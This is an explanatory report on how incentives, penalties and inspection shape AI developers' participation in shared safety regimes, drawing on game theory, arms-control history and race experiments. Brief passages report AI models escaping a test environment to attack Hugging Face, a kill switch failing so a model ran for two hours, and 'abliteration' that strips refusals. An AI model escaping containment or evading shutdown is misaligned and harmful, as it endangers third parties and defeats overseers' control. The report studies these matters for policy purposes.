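# How to get competing AI developers to join shared safety regimes: incentives, participation and the record of international agreements

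## What it means for an AI developer to join a safety regime

An AI safety regime is an arrangement through which several parties share rules, information or resources to try to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Some regimes are voluntary and others are legally binding. The most important parties are the developers, meaning here the companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. These few companies compete for the same customers. A serious accident at any one of them could hurt all the others, along with people who have never used their products, but the cost of a precaution falls on the company that takes it. Each developer therefore has some reason to hope that its rivals will take the precautions.

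Suppose a company has a new model ready, but its engineers want two more months to test whether the model can break out of the closed environment they run it in. If the company waits, its rivals sell to its customers in the meantime. If it releases the model at once and the model later breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers first, and governments and the public may then turn against the whole industry. Two OpenAI models did escape a test environment in July 2026 and attack Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026).

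*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned and undesirable harm. This definition covers how people use the system as well as its technical properties, but excludes intentional harm. Agreements between developers tend to be broader. The Paris Call, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026, also covers deliberate misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

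### Three kinds of regime

Common safety standards set out what every member must do before and after it releases a model. The nearest thing to a joint standards body among the leading companies is the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. SAFA would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors, according to 李's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

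Under standards of this sort, a member spends money and time and lets outsiders examine its models, and a bad result may delay a sale. In return, it gets a credential to show to customers and governments, and a hand in writing the rules, which may be the more valuable of the two. 李 recounts that the White House had told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government went further, so these founders could be drafting what regulators later adopt. Some people in the industry fear that this will make SAFA a barrier to entry for competitors, especially those that publish their models openly.

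Information sharing requires less money but more candour. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, is a working example. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies now use the Forum to exchange information about "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider breaches the terms of service of an expensive model by training a cheap imitation on its answers. Each member tells its rivals what it has seen on its own systems, and in return it can recognise the same pattern sooner when a copier targets it.

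Sharing information about such copying is easy, however, because every member gains from catching the copiers and none has to admit a failure of its own. US officials say the copying costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. Information about a developer's own failures is harder to share, because disclosure embarrasses the company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other firms revealed further escapes by their models, often weeks or months late and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

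In pooled incident response, members combine staff, tools or money to deal with failures and attacks. The closest example at the end of 2026 is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws, which AI models now find faster than people can sort through them. The White House created it by executive order, and the Treasury, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War manage it. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes how Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates and helps to decide which flaws to patch first. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure voluntarily contribute findings and effort, accept some uncertainty about liability and confidentiality, and receive validated warnings and quicker patches. But Gold Eagle deals with software flaws generally and does not provide a joint response if a developer loses control of its own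 model. On that subject, the Paris signatories said only that they saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

### Which developers a regime needs

There is no agreed list of frontier developers. A reasonable place to start is the American companies that signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge of September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Nvidia is included chiefly as the leading maker of AI chips, though it also trains models. Microsoft builds its own models and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada are smaller, and both signed the Paris Call. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI.

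Most Chinese models are open-weight, according to Hindustan Times, meaning that the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Meta and Mistral have also published models this way. This complicates any safety regime, because a developer cannot recall or switch off the copies that others hold. The Paris Call reflects this difficulty. Its developers promise ways to shut down model operations "within their control", which leaves out downloaded copies, and they acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

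The definition of "frontier" therefore has practical and financial consequences. SAFA's planners intend to write benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. They expect to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round, though a developer could be included later if it builds a sufficiently capable model. A narrow first round is easier to organise, but it initially leaves out some of the developers whose models are hardest to recall.

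### Companies and states as parties

Both companies and states can join safety regimes. Companies sign pledges and join industry bodies, which they can do quickly because a chief executive can commit the company. States make treaties and declarations with one another, and a treaty takes longer to reach a developer. A government signs it, the legislature approves it where the constitution requires that, the state writes the duties into its own law, and a regulator applies that law to companies on its territory. A company can then avoid the duties only by moving abroad, giving up the market or breaking the law. If a state signs a treaty but passes no law, its companies have no new duties.

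Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the leaders of the G20 group of large economies to ratify a global agreement on AI between states at their Manchester summit in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The same article describes a company-level effort in late 2026, when the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for responsible AI with representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic present. Some agreements between states about AI don't concern developers' conduct. For example, the San Francisco Declaration, which the UAE and several other countries signed in November 2026, deals with protecting AI supply chains from theft and hostile acquisition, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

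The Paris Call contains commitments by both governments and developers. The governments agreed to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, while the developers accepted duties of disclosure and control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although their own government did not, and neither China's government nor Google nor Meta had signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. A company can evidently sign without its government, but then nobody at home holds it to its promise. One central clause also refers to standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so it has little effect where no such standards exist.

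### Signing, complying and changing behaviour

A developer signs an agreement when it publicly accepts the text, and complies when its conduct matches the text. The agreement changes the developer's behaviour only if it would otherwise have acted differently. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a driver who never exceeds 40 can sign and keep a pledge to stay below 50, but the pledge doesn't make the road any safer.

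Signing can commit a developer to almost nothing. In August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter on AI-powered cyberattacks. The letter called on frontier developers to provide "significant funding", but The Korea Times observes that it named no amounts. Without a figure, it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

A developer can also comply with an agreement without changing its conduct. Under the Paris Call, developers support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test some of its models can meet those terms by carrying on as before. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the French group CeSIA's complaint that the Call lacks teeth. The Call does lack enforcement, but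 penalties would not fix its loose wording, because a company could still comply by continuing its existing practice.

The promise to have shutdown mechanisms is more demanding, since it also covers training and use inside the company. A developer might sign in good faith and still be unable to comply. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), an automated kill switch failed during an incident on 20 September 2026, and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

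A company may also meet a pledge's terms without signing it. Google's absence from the Paris list, for example, is not evidence that it lacks a way to turn its models off. Lists of signatories are therefore weak evidence of a regime's effect. Better evidence would compare what members did before and after joining, or compare members with similar companies that stayed out. Even these comparisons could overstate the effect, because the companies that join may be the ones that had already decided to act.

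### AI safety as a public good

Economists classify goods by whether an owner can exclude people and whether one person's use leaves less for others. No one can be excluded from a public good, such as street lighting, and using it leaves no less for others. A club good isn't used up either, but its owners can exclude non-members, as a streaming service does. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues classify a stable climate and a low risk of world war as public goods, and satellite networks and academic journals as club goods. They argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company pays the full cost of its precautions but captures only part of their benefit. The result is free riding, in which some enjoy a benefit that others pay for.

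When the leaders of several rival laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued instead that laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move safely, according to Fladgate's summary. He has a point about part of the harm, since a developer whose model misbehaves loses customers and may face lawsuits. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, likewise see the risk in a race to build AI as falling more on the individual developer than climate risk does on the individual polluter. But the July attack hit Hugging Face, which was not the company running the test. Private incentives cover the losses that fall on the developer. The case for a shared regime depends on the size of the losses that fall on others, and nobody has a good estimate of those.

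Some actors may have enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term for such actors, a "privileged group", and suggest that great powers might be one in AI safety. They add that great powers acting alone could also provoke one another into racing harder.

Only some safety work is a public good. A lower risk of global disaster benefits everyone, but a database of attack methods is a club good if only members can access it. Security can be another reason to restrict access, because some safety research also makes models more capable, and publishing it would give everyone that capability.

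### The games behind the decision

An example with invented figures illustrates the remaining terms. Four equal developers can each spend 10 million dollars on a precaution that lowers each developer's expected losses by 4 million. Each precaution is therefore worth 16 million to the group, but the developer that pays for it gets back only 4 million. In a second version, the precaution works only if all four adopt it, as when any one careless company could release a danger that harms them all. If all four do adopt it, each developer's expected losses fall by 16 million. The table shows the net result for one developer, in millions of dollars.

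| One developer's choice | Benefits add up; other three pay | Benefits add up; others do not | All must act; other three pay | All must act; others do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 6 | −6 | 6 | −10 |
| Does not pay | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first version is a four-player prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. For example, two petrol stations on the same road may both want to close at night, but each stays open to win the other's customers if the other closes and to keep its own if the other stays open.

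The second version is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the others will. For example, two people who need to move a heavy wardrobe are each willing to lift it, but only if the other does too.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the left is an example, since a driver who switched sides alone would risk a crash. The dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which nobody pays. The assurance game also has a second, in which all four pay.

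In an assurance game, convincing evidence that rivals will act is enough to make joining worthwhile, but in a prisoner's dilemma a developer that fully trusts the other three still gains 6 million by staying out. Regime designers cannot tell from public statements which game the developers are in, because executives who would slow down if others did have reason to endorse a joint slowdown, and so do executives who hope that others will slow down first.

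A developer's outside option is what it gets by not joining, much as a job applicant's outside option is the best offer from another employer. In the dilemma, a developer that stays out gets 12 million if the other three continue without it and nothing if they abandon the effort, compared with 6 million if it joins. The value of staying out therefore depends on how the members would respond.

Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested parties produce a desired result. For example, a parent can get two children to divide a cake fairly by letting one cut it and the other choose the first slice. For the four developers, a members-only benefit or a charge on outsiders worth more than 6 million would make joining the better choice even when everyone else has joined. Han and colleagues suggest that compliant teams could share knowledge with one another and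 withhold it from violators, or that a central institution could control access to a common pool. They also say that an incentive should benefit the recipient much more than it burdens the provider. Club goods fit this criterion well because admitting one more member to a shared database takes little from the existing members, unless the newcomer is a rival who can use what it learns against them.

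## Why a developer may do better outside

In the example with four developers, each precaution cost a fixed 10 million dollars. In a race, a careful developer also loses some of its competitive position to its rivals. A developer that stays outside a safety regime remains free to skip precautions and gain at the expense of careful rivals. The value of this freedom depends on how likely skipping precautions is to cause a disaster that ruins the developer too.

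### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful, each expects 50. If only one cuts corners, it expects 80 and the careful one expects 20. If both cut corners, each expects 50 again. But each developer that cuts corners adds an independent chance *d* of a disaster that reduces both payoffs to zero. Both expected payoffs are therefore multiplied by (1 − *d*) if one developer cuts corners, and by (1 − *d*)² if both do.

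If its rival is careful, a developer expects 50 from taking care and 80(1 − *d*) from cutting corners, so it does better by cutting corners as long as *d* is below 0.375. If its rival cuts corners, it expects 20(1 − *d*) from taking care and 50(1 − *d*)² from cutting corners, so it does better by cutting corners as long as *d* is below 0.6. The table shows what one developer expects at four levels of risk.

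| *d* | Both careful | It alone cuts corners | It alone is careful | Both cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 64 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 48 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 24 | 6 | 4.5 |

When the risk *d* is below 0.375, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.2, for example, both developers cut corners and end up with 32 each instead of 50. Between 0.375 and 0.6 it is an assurance game, in which a developer does better by being careful only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to be careful too. It must put that chance above 75% when *d* is 0.4, but only above 20% when *d* is 0.5. Above 0.6, a developer does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

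Nobody knows the true value of *d*, so each developer acts on its own estimate. Suppose one believes that *d* is 0.2 and the other that it is 0.5, and each knows what the other thinks. The optimist cuts corners whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist would be careful if its rival were, but because the optimist cuts corners, the pessimist expects 12.5 from cutting corners and 10 from being careful. It therefore cuts corners too, even though it puts the resulting chance of disaster at 75%.

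The mechanism a regime needs therefore depends on what developers believe about the risk. If both believe that *d* is 0.5, good evidence that the other is taking care is enough. If both believe it is 0.2, the regime needs a reward for care or a charge on corner-cutting of more than 16 to make care the better choice in every case. Research that convinced both developers that the risk was 0.5 could replace the reward or the charge.

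The payoffs include only the developers' own losses. If *d* is 0.01, joint corner-cutting lowers each developer's payoff by less than 1, so they have little reason to negotiate about it, even though the public faces an almost 2% chance of disaster.

### More teams and better information

The thresholds also depend on how much a developer gains by cutting corners. If a developer cutting corners alone could expect only 60 instead of 80, being careful would be the better choice whatever others did once *d* passed 0.2. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) builds a model around this relation, with any number of teams each trying to build the first powerful AI.

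Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with a probability equal to its *s*. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

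Take a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own. If it lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and a win instead of a loss is worth *s* times *e*. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the one case in *n* in which it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. Gain and cost balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

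| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Openness about capabilities can, surprisingly, make a race less safe. When all capabilities are public, the leading team knows how close the runner-up is. If the gap is small, the leader has to lower its own safety until the runner-up no longer finds overtaking worth the risk. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't respond to a close race this way.

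Extra teams reduce the danger, however, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* at 6, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Public information can also be safer than private information when skill and enmity are both low.

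These results matter for the design of a regime because outside tests of an AI system can show rivals how capable it is, and the danger in the paper comes from knowledge of capabilities. The paper's model doesn't include teams inspecting one another's precautions, so it is no argument against such inspections. It does suggest keeping the results of capability tests from competitors, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

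### A race of many steps

Companies choose between speed and care many times before anyone wins, and they can react to one another's choices. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race of repeated steps. At each step, a developer either plays safe, which costs 1, or plays unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward 1.5 times as fast. The developers split a market worth 4 at each step, in proportion to their speed. After costs, two safe developers make 1 each and two unsafe ones make 2 each. If only one plays safe, it makes 0.6 and its rival makes 2.4.

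The developer that finishes first takes a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that has always played unsafe then loses everything with probability *p*, and one that played unsafe half the time runs half that risk. The prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 safe steps, so the market income hardly matters. Two safe developers each earn about 50 per step from the prize. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and each earn about 75 × (1 − *p*) per step on average. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, earning about 150 × (1 − *p*) per step on average, and leaves the safe one almost nothing.

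Developers as a group do better with safe play when 50 exceeds 75(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 0.33. But developers in the model tend to copy whoever does best, so unsafe play spreads whenever it has the higher average payoff against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It does when *p* is below 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe play takes over even though all the developers would be better off if they all played safe. For a speed advantage of *s*, the two limits are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

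With these payoffs, a developer facing a safe rival gains by switching to unsafe play only when *p* is below about 0.67, so only that part of this range is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.67 and 0.78, the developers face an assurance game, which still ends badly because a safe developer that misjudges its rival loses nearly everything.

In many repeated games, cooperation survives because players copy each other's last move, so anyone who cheats is soon cheated in return. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, report that copying doesn't sustain safe play when the race is short. The copier plays safe in the first round and falls half a step behind an unsafe rival. Both then move at the same speed, so the copier never catches up and the rival wins the prize. Retaliation works better in a very long race,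 where the income at each step outweighs the distant prize. At a *p* of 0.6, unsafe play dominates short races, while safe play and copying prevail in long ones.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulating a short race helps only in the range between the two limits, and that below 0.33 it would hold back useful innovation. This conclusion needs caution because they measure welfare by the racers' average payoff, and a risk that suits every racer may not suit people outside the race.

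The number and position of rivals may matter too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated races among 100 to 1,024 developers and found that unsafe play was much less common when a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few. This probably doesn't carry over to frontier AI, where a handful of companies all watch one another.

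### What makes cooperation likelier

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) among the researchers who warn that strategic competition may undermine cooperation on responsible AI development. In the two-developer example, at a risk of 0.2, cooperation becomes more likely if each developer gets more than 50 when both are careful, perhaps because customers pay extra when they trust the whole industry. It also becomes more likely if a developer gets less than 64 by cutting corners alone, if a careful developer gets more than 16 when its rival cuts corners, or if each gets less than 32 when both cut corners.

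Such changes can work together. Lowering the payoff for cutting corners alone from 64 to 45 turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which trust between the developers starts to matter. If the payoff for being careful against a careless rival then rises from 16 to 35, each developer does better by being careful whatever the other does.

### Experiments with people and language models

All of these models assume that players follow their incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han tested what people would do in an online experiment, which 340 of 471 recruits completed. Each played a company racing against one other, with the same payoffs per round as in Han's model. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had made more progress won 100, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability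 that rose with its share of unsafe choices up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured in an earlier task, didn't predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a 10% maximum, which differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The regression estimates suggest that unsafe play was more common at 10%, as one would expect, although a caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

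The more interesting patterns come from unplanned analyses. The best-supported is that a player whose opponent had just played unsafe had more than twice the odds of playing unsafe next. But in the type of analysis the researchers had registered, the estimate was smaller and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead played unsafe less often after a round in which both had played safe, but the estimate was significant with one set of controls (*p* = 0.048) and not with another (*p* = 0.113). The rules may also produce some of the effect. Only winners could suffer the setback, so a player who expected to lose risked nothing by speeding up.

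*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models and people played the same game, using 60 records of play from each of seven models and the records of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The researchers sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. People's games included all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's included only two.

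These figures don't reliably rank the models by caution. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models may not even understand the game. In a test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

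Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. Armstrong predicted that extra teams usually add danger. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs changed too, so these results hardly test Armstrong's prediction.

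Even a perfect experiment of this kind would leave out much of what influences a company's decisions. The players knew the odds of a setback and saw each other's last move, while developers have to guess the odds and often can't see what precautions their rivals take. An unsafe choice in the experiment could bring a disaster only on the player who made it, but a developer's can harm people who have no part in the race. Developers also answer to investors and regulators, have reputations to protect, and can talk to one another. Some of these differences encourage care and others don't, so the 56% isn't an estimate of how often a company would cut corners. The human experiment does suggest that people tend to become careless when others are, even when little is at stake. If executives do the same, a developer that wrongly believes its rival is cutting corners could start a race that neither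 wanted.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

A developer may leave safety to its customers as well as its rivals, and a rule that applies to the wrong company can encourage this. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialists that adapt its product for uses such as healthcare or law. The developer first invests in the product's performance and safety. A specialist then invests further in both and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

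A simplified example with invented figures shows how a minimum can backfire. Suppose safety is the only investment. Each point of safety brings in 20 of revenue, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and whoever adds *x* points pays *x*². Without a rule, each party adds 5 points, so the product reaches 10. Each earns 100, spends 25 and keeps 75.

Now the regulator bars the specialist from selling any product with a safety level below 8. If the developer adds no safety, the specialist has to supply all 8 points at a cost of 64. It still makes 16, so it stays in business. The developer collects 80 and spends nothing, which is more than the 75 it made before. The rule has lowered the product's safety level from 10 to 8.

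A minimum of 7 would have changed nothing in this example, and one of 12 would have raised safety. Laufer and colleagues find more generally that a rule backfires only if its minimum is no higher than the level the market would have reached without it. They prove that a rule that backfires exists across a broad class of games in which costs rise with the square of the investment. A rule that applies only to the general-purpose developer does not backfire.

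Rules that bind both parties can even make both better off. If the developer in the example must reach 10 points and the specialist 20, each adds 10 and makes 100 instead of 75. Without the rules, neither would go that far, because each would pay the full cost of its extra points and receive only half the revenue from them. A developer in this position has a selfish reason to want binding rules, provided they also bind its business partners.

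The backfiring result depends on the order of moves. The developer invests first, knowing that the law will oblige the specialist to make up any shortfall. The model also has only one general-purpose developer, so the specialist can't switch to a safer competitor. The result also requires that the specialist be able to supply the missing safety. A company that sells software to hospitals can add checks to an AI model's answers, but it can do nothing about an AI model that escapes from the developer's test environment before it is sold.

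## Joining and complying as separate conditions

A developer that joins a safety regime can still break its rules in secret. A regime therefore has to meet two conditions. The participation condition is that a developer does at least as well by joining and keeping the rules as by staying outside. The compliance condition is that a member does at least as well by keeping the rules as by secretly breaking them. A harsh penalty helps with compliance but can hurt participation, because an honest developer may fear being punished for an inspector's mistake.

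### A floor and a ceiling for penalties

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrates both conditions with a small, informal model that uses invented numbers. A developer gains *V* from membership and loses *C* by keeping the rules. A member that cheats avoids losing *C* and gains a further *G*, perhaps by releasing an AI model sooner, but loses *H* by hiding what it did. The regime imposes a penalty *F* on a cheat with probability *p* and, by mistake, on an honest member with probability *q*. A developer that stays outside gets 0.

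An honest member can then expect *V* − *C* − *qF*, and a cheat can expect *V* + *G* − *H* − *pF*. Comparing these with each other and with 0 gives the two conditions:

Comply if (*p* − *q*)*F* > *G* + *C* − *H*

Join if *V* − *C* − *qF* > 0

*V* should include only what a developer would lose by staying outside. Club goods therefore count towards it, but public goods do not.

Suppose, in millions of dollars, that *V* is 48, *C* is 20, *G* is 35 and *H* is 10. Before any penalty, cheating pays 45 more than honesty. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.06, each extra million of penalty costs a cheat 0.44 million more than it costs an honest member, on average. The penalty, *F*, must therefore exceed 45 ÷ 0.44, or about 102, to deter cheating. But an honest member makes 28 before penalties and expects to lose 6% of *F* through mistakes, so it won't join if *F* is above 28 ÷ 0.06, or about 467.

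| Penalty | Joins and keeps the rules | Joins and cheats | Stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 48 | 0 |
| 200 | 16 | −27 | 0 |
| 500 | −2 | −177 | 0 |

More accurate enforcement is safer than harsher enforcement. Raising *p*, the chance that a cheat is punished, to 0.8 lowers the minimum penalty that deters cheating (the floor) from 102 to 61 and leaves the maximum penalty at which developers will still join (the ceiling) unchanged. Halving *q*, the chance that an honest member is punished, to 0.03 lowers the floor slightly, to 96, and doubles the ceiling to 933. If the regime punishes honest members as often as cheats, no penalty works. Because *p* measures punishment and not detection, it is zero if the other members notice a violation but do nothing about it.

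### When the penalty is the end of cooperation

An industry body may have no power to fine anyone, but its members can stop cooperating with one that cheats. Suppose the figures above now apply every year and the only penalty is permanent expulsion. Let *δ* be the chance that the race to build powerful AI is still undecided a year later, and assume membership is worth nothing once somebody has won.

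An honest member makes 28 this year. It is still a member next year if the race continues and the regime doesn't expel it by mistake. The total value of membership, *W*, is therefore 28 + *δ*(1 − *q*)*W*, which works out as 28 ÷ (1 − 0.94*δ*). Expulsion costs a member next year's value of membership, or *δW*, which takes the place of the fine:

Comply if (*p* − *q*)*δW* > *G* + *C* − *H*

As before, a developer keeps the rules only if the penalty for cheating exceeds 102. If it sees a 10% chance each year that the race will end, *δ* is 0.9 and it would lose about 164 if expelled, so it keeps the rules. At a 20% chance, it would lose only about 90, so it cheats. The dividing line is about 18% a year, so cooperation breaks down if developers expect the race to last less than about six years on average.

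Han and colleagues' finding that retaliation fails in short races rests on similar reasoning. Retaliation also fails in a longer race if a developer believes the race is short, or believes that its rivals think so and will cheat. The developer then expects little from future cooperation and has less reason to protect it. A fine that a court can collect immediately doesn't depend on the value of future cooperation.

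### What inspectors might learn

A regime can usually raise *p* by inspecting its members more closely. Inspectors at an AI company might see how it trains its models or what it plans to release next, and that information could reach a rival. Let *E* be the expected cost of exposing this information. Inspectors visit honest members and cheats alike, so *E* doesn't change the comparison between honesty and cheating. The floor stays at 102, but the participation condition becomes *V* − *C* − *E* − *qF* > 0.

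With *E* at 25, an honest member makes only 3 before penalties. The ceiling falls to 3 ÷ 0.06, or 50, which is below the floor, so no penalty works. Expulsion doesn't work either, because membership would be worth only 50 even if the race never ended. In this example, the regime becomes impossible once *E* exceeds about 22.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely agree to arms control because inspectors checking for cheating would also learn things that would help in a war. The usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, is not enough in their view, because a state could remove this fear by giving the other side enough access. If inspectors would notice any cheating immediately, neither side would need to trust the other, and both would save the cost of an arms race. They infer that states must have another reason to refuse access.

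In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. With slightly simplified symbols, the first state will keep an agreement if:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλN* − *k*

Here *δ* is the weight the state gives to the next period, and *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period. If the attempt hasn't succeeded, monitors detect it with probability *τ*. *S* is the surplus the agreement creates by sparing both sides from arming or fighting. *N* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying to build them. The left side is what the state risks losing, since the agreement ends if the weapons appear or monitors catch the attempt, and the right side is what it can hope to gain.

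Monitoring must be good enough to satisfy this inequality, a condition Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It is harder to meet if a weapon is quick to build or would be decisive. Under their security requirement, monitoring must not reveal so much that the other state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more access than is safe.

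The company example can show the same trade-off. Suppose that closer inspection raises both *p* and *E*, while the other figures stay the same:

| Monitoring | *p* | *E* | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside only | 0.1 | 0 | 1,125 | 467 |
| Limited inspection | 0.3 | 5 | 188 | 383 |
| Unrestricted inspection | 0.5 | 25 | 102 | 50 |

Only limited inspection leaves a workable range of penalties.

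Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in several historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count because they took years to build in open shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft because factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and only inspectors could have tracked the change. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. In Iraq before 2003, the office that concealed weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspecting it thoroughly would have helped those trying to overthrow him, so Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had abandoned the weapons.

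This evidence is limited because Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on what officials said about the risks of inspection, and officials who oppose an agreement for other reasons may use secrecy as an excuse. Domestic politics may also matter. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

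### The INF Treaty and inspection at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a good test of the argument because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over inspections twice, with different results. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were on mobile launchers, so satellites could not track them reliably.

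In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and other secrets. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, both sides accepted a narrower design.

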